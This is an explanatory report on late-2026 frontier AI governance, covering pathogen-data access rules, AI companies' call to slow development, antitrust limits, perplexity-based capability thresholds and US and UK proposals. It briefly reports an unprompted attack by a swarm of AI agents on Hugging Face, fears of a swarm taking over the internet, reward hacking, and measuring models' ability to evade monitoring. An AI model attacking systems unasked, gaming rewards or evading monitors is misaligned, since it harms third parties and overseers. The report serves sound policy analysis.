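No government is publicly known to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described them as a proposal in September. In August the Belfer Center found that the United States had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. A presidential order of May 2025 had called for a new policy on dangerous biological research, but the White House had not published the policy. According to CGSR, the government has also stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating function.

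The closest working model is an NIH database of human genetic and clinical information. Researchers need a committee's approval for the more sensitive datasets and can use the most sensitive only on approved cloud systems. The NIH built these controls mainly to protect patients' privacy, but the Belfer Center wants the NIH to extend them to more of the data used to train AI. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) also calls for managed access, partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems.

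NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) describes the Web of Biological Data Act, a bill before Congress that members of both parties introduced in June. Under the bill, a national laboratory would give American researchers a single secure point of access to data from many sources, starting with a pilot within a year. NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, presents the bill as a way to stay ahead of China, which it accuses of using the world's public data while closing off its own. The bill would help American scientists find data, but it offers little to scientists elsewhere, and its main purpose is not to sort pathogen data by risk.

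In October the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats using AI. The lab is backed by up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). For now, governments are doing more to build their own biological data and AI than to agree on who else may use them.

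## Proposals for companies and governments to limit advanced AI

Export licences, lists of approved users and rules on pathogen data all control who gets a capability. In autumn 2026 the leading American AI companies proposed slowing down together to control how fast anyone creates new capabilities. The British government and members of Congress also had plans. None of these plans had become law by early December 2026, and each would let someone decide when a model is too capable.

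### The companies' call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

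Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the most feasible of these agreements and a speed limit on self-improving AI is the hardest.

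Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the evaluators monitor, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute.

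Embedded evaluators could tell the public that a company had broken a promise, but they could not stop the company from breaking it. A company that had let them in voluntarily could presumably ask them to leave.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Suppose two developers would each get a benefit of 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. A developer that raced alone would get 4 and leave the other with 1. Whatever one developer does, the other does better by racing, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cites a paper by Amanda Askell and others that describes the race on safety as this kind of problem. A company may also keep racing because it believes it is more careful than its rivals.

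AI companies deciding whether to slow development can face the same incentives as two shops deciding whether to cut prices. The shops would both earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but antitrust law forbids such agreements because customers would pay more. A joint slowdown might protect the public, but it could also benefit the companies. Each could keep selling its current model and postpone the large cost of developing the next one, without fearing that a competitor would release something better.

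The main US law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. An agreement to stop developing certain models is a hard case because it limits what the companies produce but has a purpose other than profit.

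Safety may not count for much when courts weigh an agreement between competitors under the rule of reason. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition made them reckless would be making a similar argument.

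Companies also have little official advice on collaborating with competitors. The US antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on the subject, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, according to the agencies' statement quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on whether to issue new guidelines, according to the Mercatus Center.

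### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) makes the general case for changing antitrust policy. Joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from collaborating even when the benefits are clear.

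Senators Banks and Schiff had already introduced a bill in July to let AI companies share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Letting companies warn each other about a new kind of attack is easy to justify, since it gives them little opportunity to raise prices or hold back products.

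The companies also went much further, asking both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

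Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose structuring the companies' safety talks instead, as a stopgap until there is "real leadership" in Washington. They suspect that the companies could do a lot without an exemption, and other evidence supports this. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

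None of this fully answers Amodei, because a company can publish its safety research or pause its own training, but a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is a good reason to allow some binding agreements, but not to let the companies write them in private. If a few leading developers could lawfully agree on a maximum pace, a start-up would have to compete under rules its rivals had written, or stay outside the agreement and look irresponsible. An antitrust exemption would be much safer if it named the permitted subjects, required officials to attend the meetings, made the agreements public and expired after a year or two.

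Even a generous US exemption would not protect the companies everywhere. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Its only comparable guidance on standards that competitors agree on is about sustainability.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman favoured measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier.

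Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the second and so on for n tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives to the correct tokens. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, the average negative log is about 1.386 and the perplexity is exp(1.386) ≈ 4. The model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

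Developers usually report the average before taking the exponential and call it the loss. OpenAI measures it on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%, while the models went from writing passable essays to doing original mathematics.

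A limit on perplexity would therefore have to be precise, but nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which score. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at the scores OpenAI has published. Unlike a limit on compute, however, a limit on perplexity would also capture progress from more efficient training. Developers can also measure perplexity early, before the later stages of training.

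### Kaplan's objections

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but objected that loss does not register any improvement from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared losses with an index of overall capability that Anthropic calculates. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

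| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have distorted the shape of its graph.

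Kaplan also warns that a company could change its score without changing its model's capability, for example by changing how text is split into tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/8 to the correct next word. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 8. If the word is three tokens, each with probability 1/2, the combined probability is still 1/8 but the perplexity is 2. Each company also tests on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the companies' losses fall, not the losses themselves.

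Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained for rewards can learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend. He would rather combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers, but they take more judgement to assess, so whoever assessed them would have more power.

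### Who would enforce the limit

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Pachocki said companies should pass the first limit only once their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. But if the companies choose the milestone and judge whether they have reached it, the limit will bind them only as long as they want it to.

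Embedded evaluators could repeat the tests on each company's private code, but they would need someone to report violations to. Without a government or an enforceable contract, the other companies' main sanction would be to abandon the agreement and race again, which would punish everyone.

Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, the closest thing to an agreement so far. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding.

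### Three bills in Congress

A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and not each other. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
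|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | A group with one Republican backer, as a draft for discussion |
| Evidence about a model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations, with approval needed before release | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Other powers | – | – | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

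Schiff's bill would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model until officials approved it. A slow regulator could then stop a model by failing to answer, unless the law set a deadline. If officials only have the power to block a release, they have to act and explain themselves to stop it. But Trahan's bill would give them no binding standards to apply, so a developer would find it harder to predict or dispute their decision.

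Unless Congress wrote a different procedure into these laws, a developer could appeal an agency's decision to a federal court, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Congress has exempted export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, from most such review. Any of the three bills could give developers more legal protection than Anthropic had, provided it also stopped officials from using export controls instead. Courts can suspend a measure within weeks, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon dispute, but they may refuse. A developer whose model is only months ahead of its rivals may have lost that lead by the time it wins a final ruling.

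All three proposals would move power to the executive branch, since the Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure. But none of them would override stronger state laws, so a state could still protect its residents if federal officials were too lenient. The SAFE AI Act would also let people harmed by a model sue its developer without waiting for a regulator. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, however, which is a long time if Amodei is right about the pace of progress.

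### The Manchester Compact

American laws and agreements do not bind Chinese developers. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

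The compact could spread authority more widely than the American proposals, because countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia belong to the G20 and would help to write it. But the United States and China are also members, and are unlikely to accept a strict rule they dislike. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now Britain would have little to enforce at home.

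### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The economic argument behind such accusations is that compliance costs are largely fixed. If a rule cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but half the revenue of a developer that brings in $100 million a year.

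Amodei's answer, according to Lawfare, is that rules should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. This solves most of the problem, because anyone who trains a frontier model already spends far more than $50 million. Approval delays are harder to address, because an established company can live on sales of its older models while it waits, but a newcomer waiting to release its first competitive model may have no other income. A firm deadline for approval decisions would help newcomers more than lower fees would.

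Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He may have been giving up the most or protecting a lead. Outsiders can't know his motives, but they can examine how a limit would work. If the leader is six months ahead and every company must stop at the same fixed ceiling, its competitors can catch up while it waits. They can't catch up under a shared maximum rate of improvement if the leader keeps improving at that rate. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to a fixed ceiling, while Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress are closer to a shared maximum rate.
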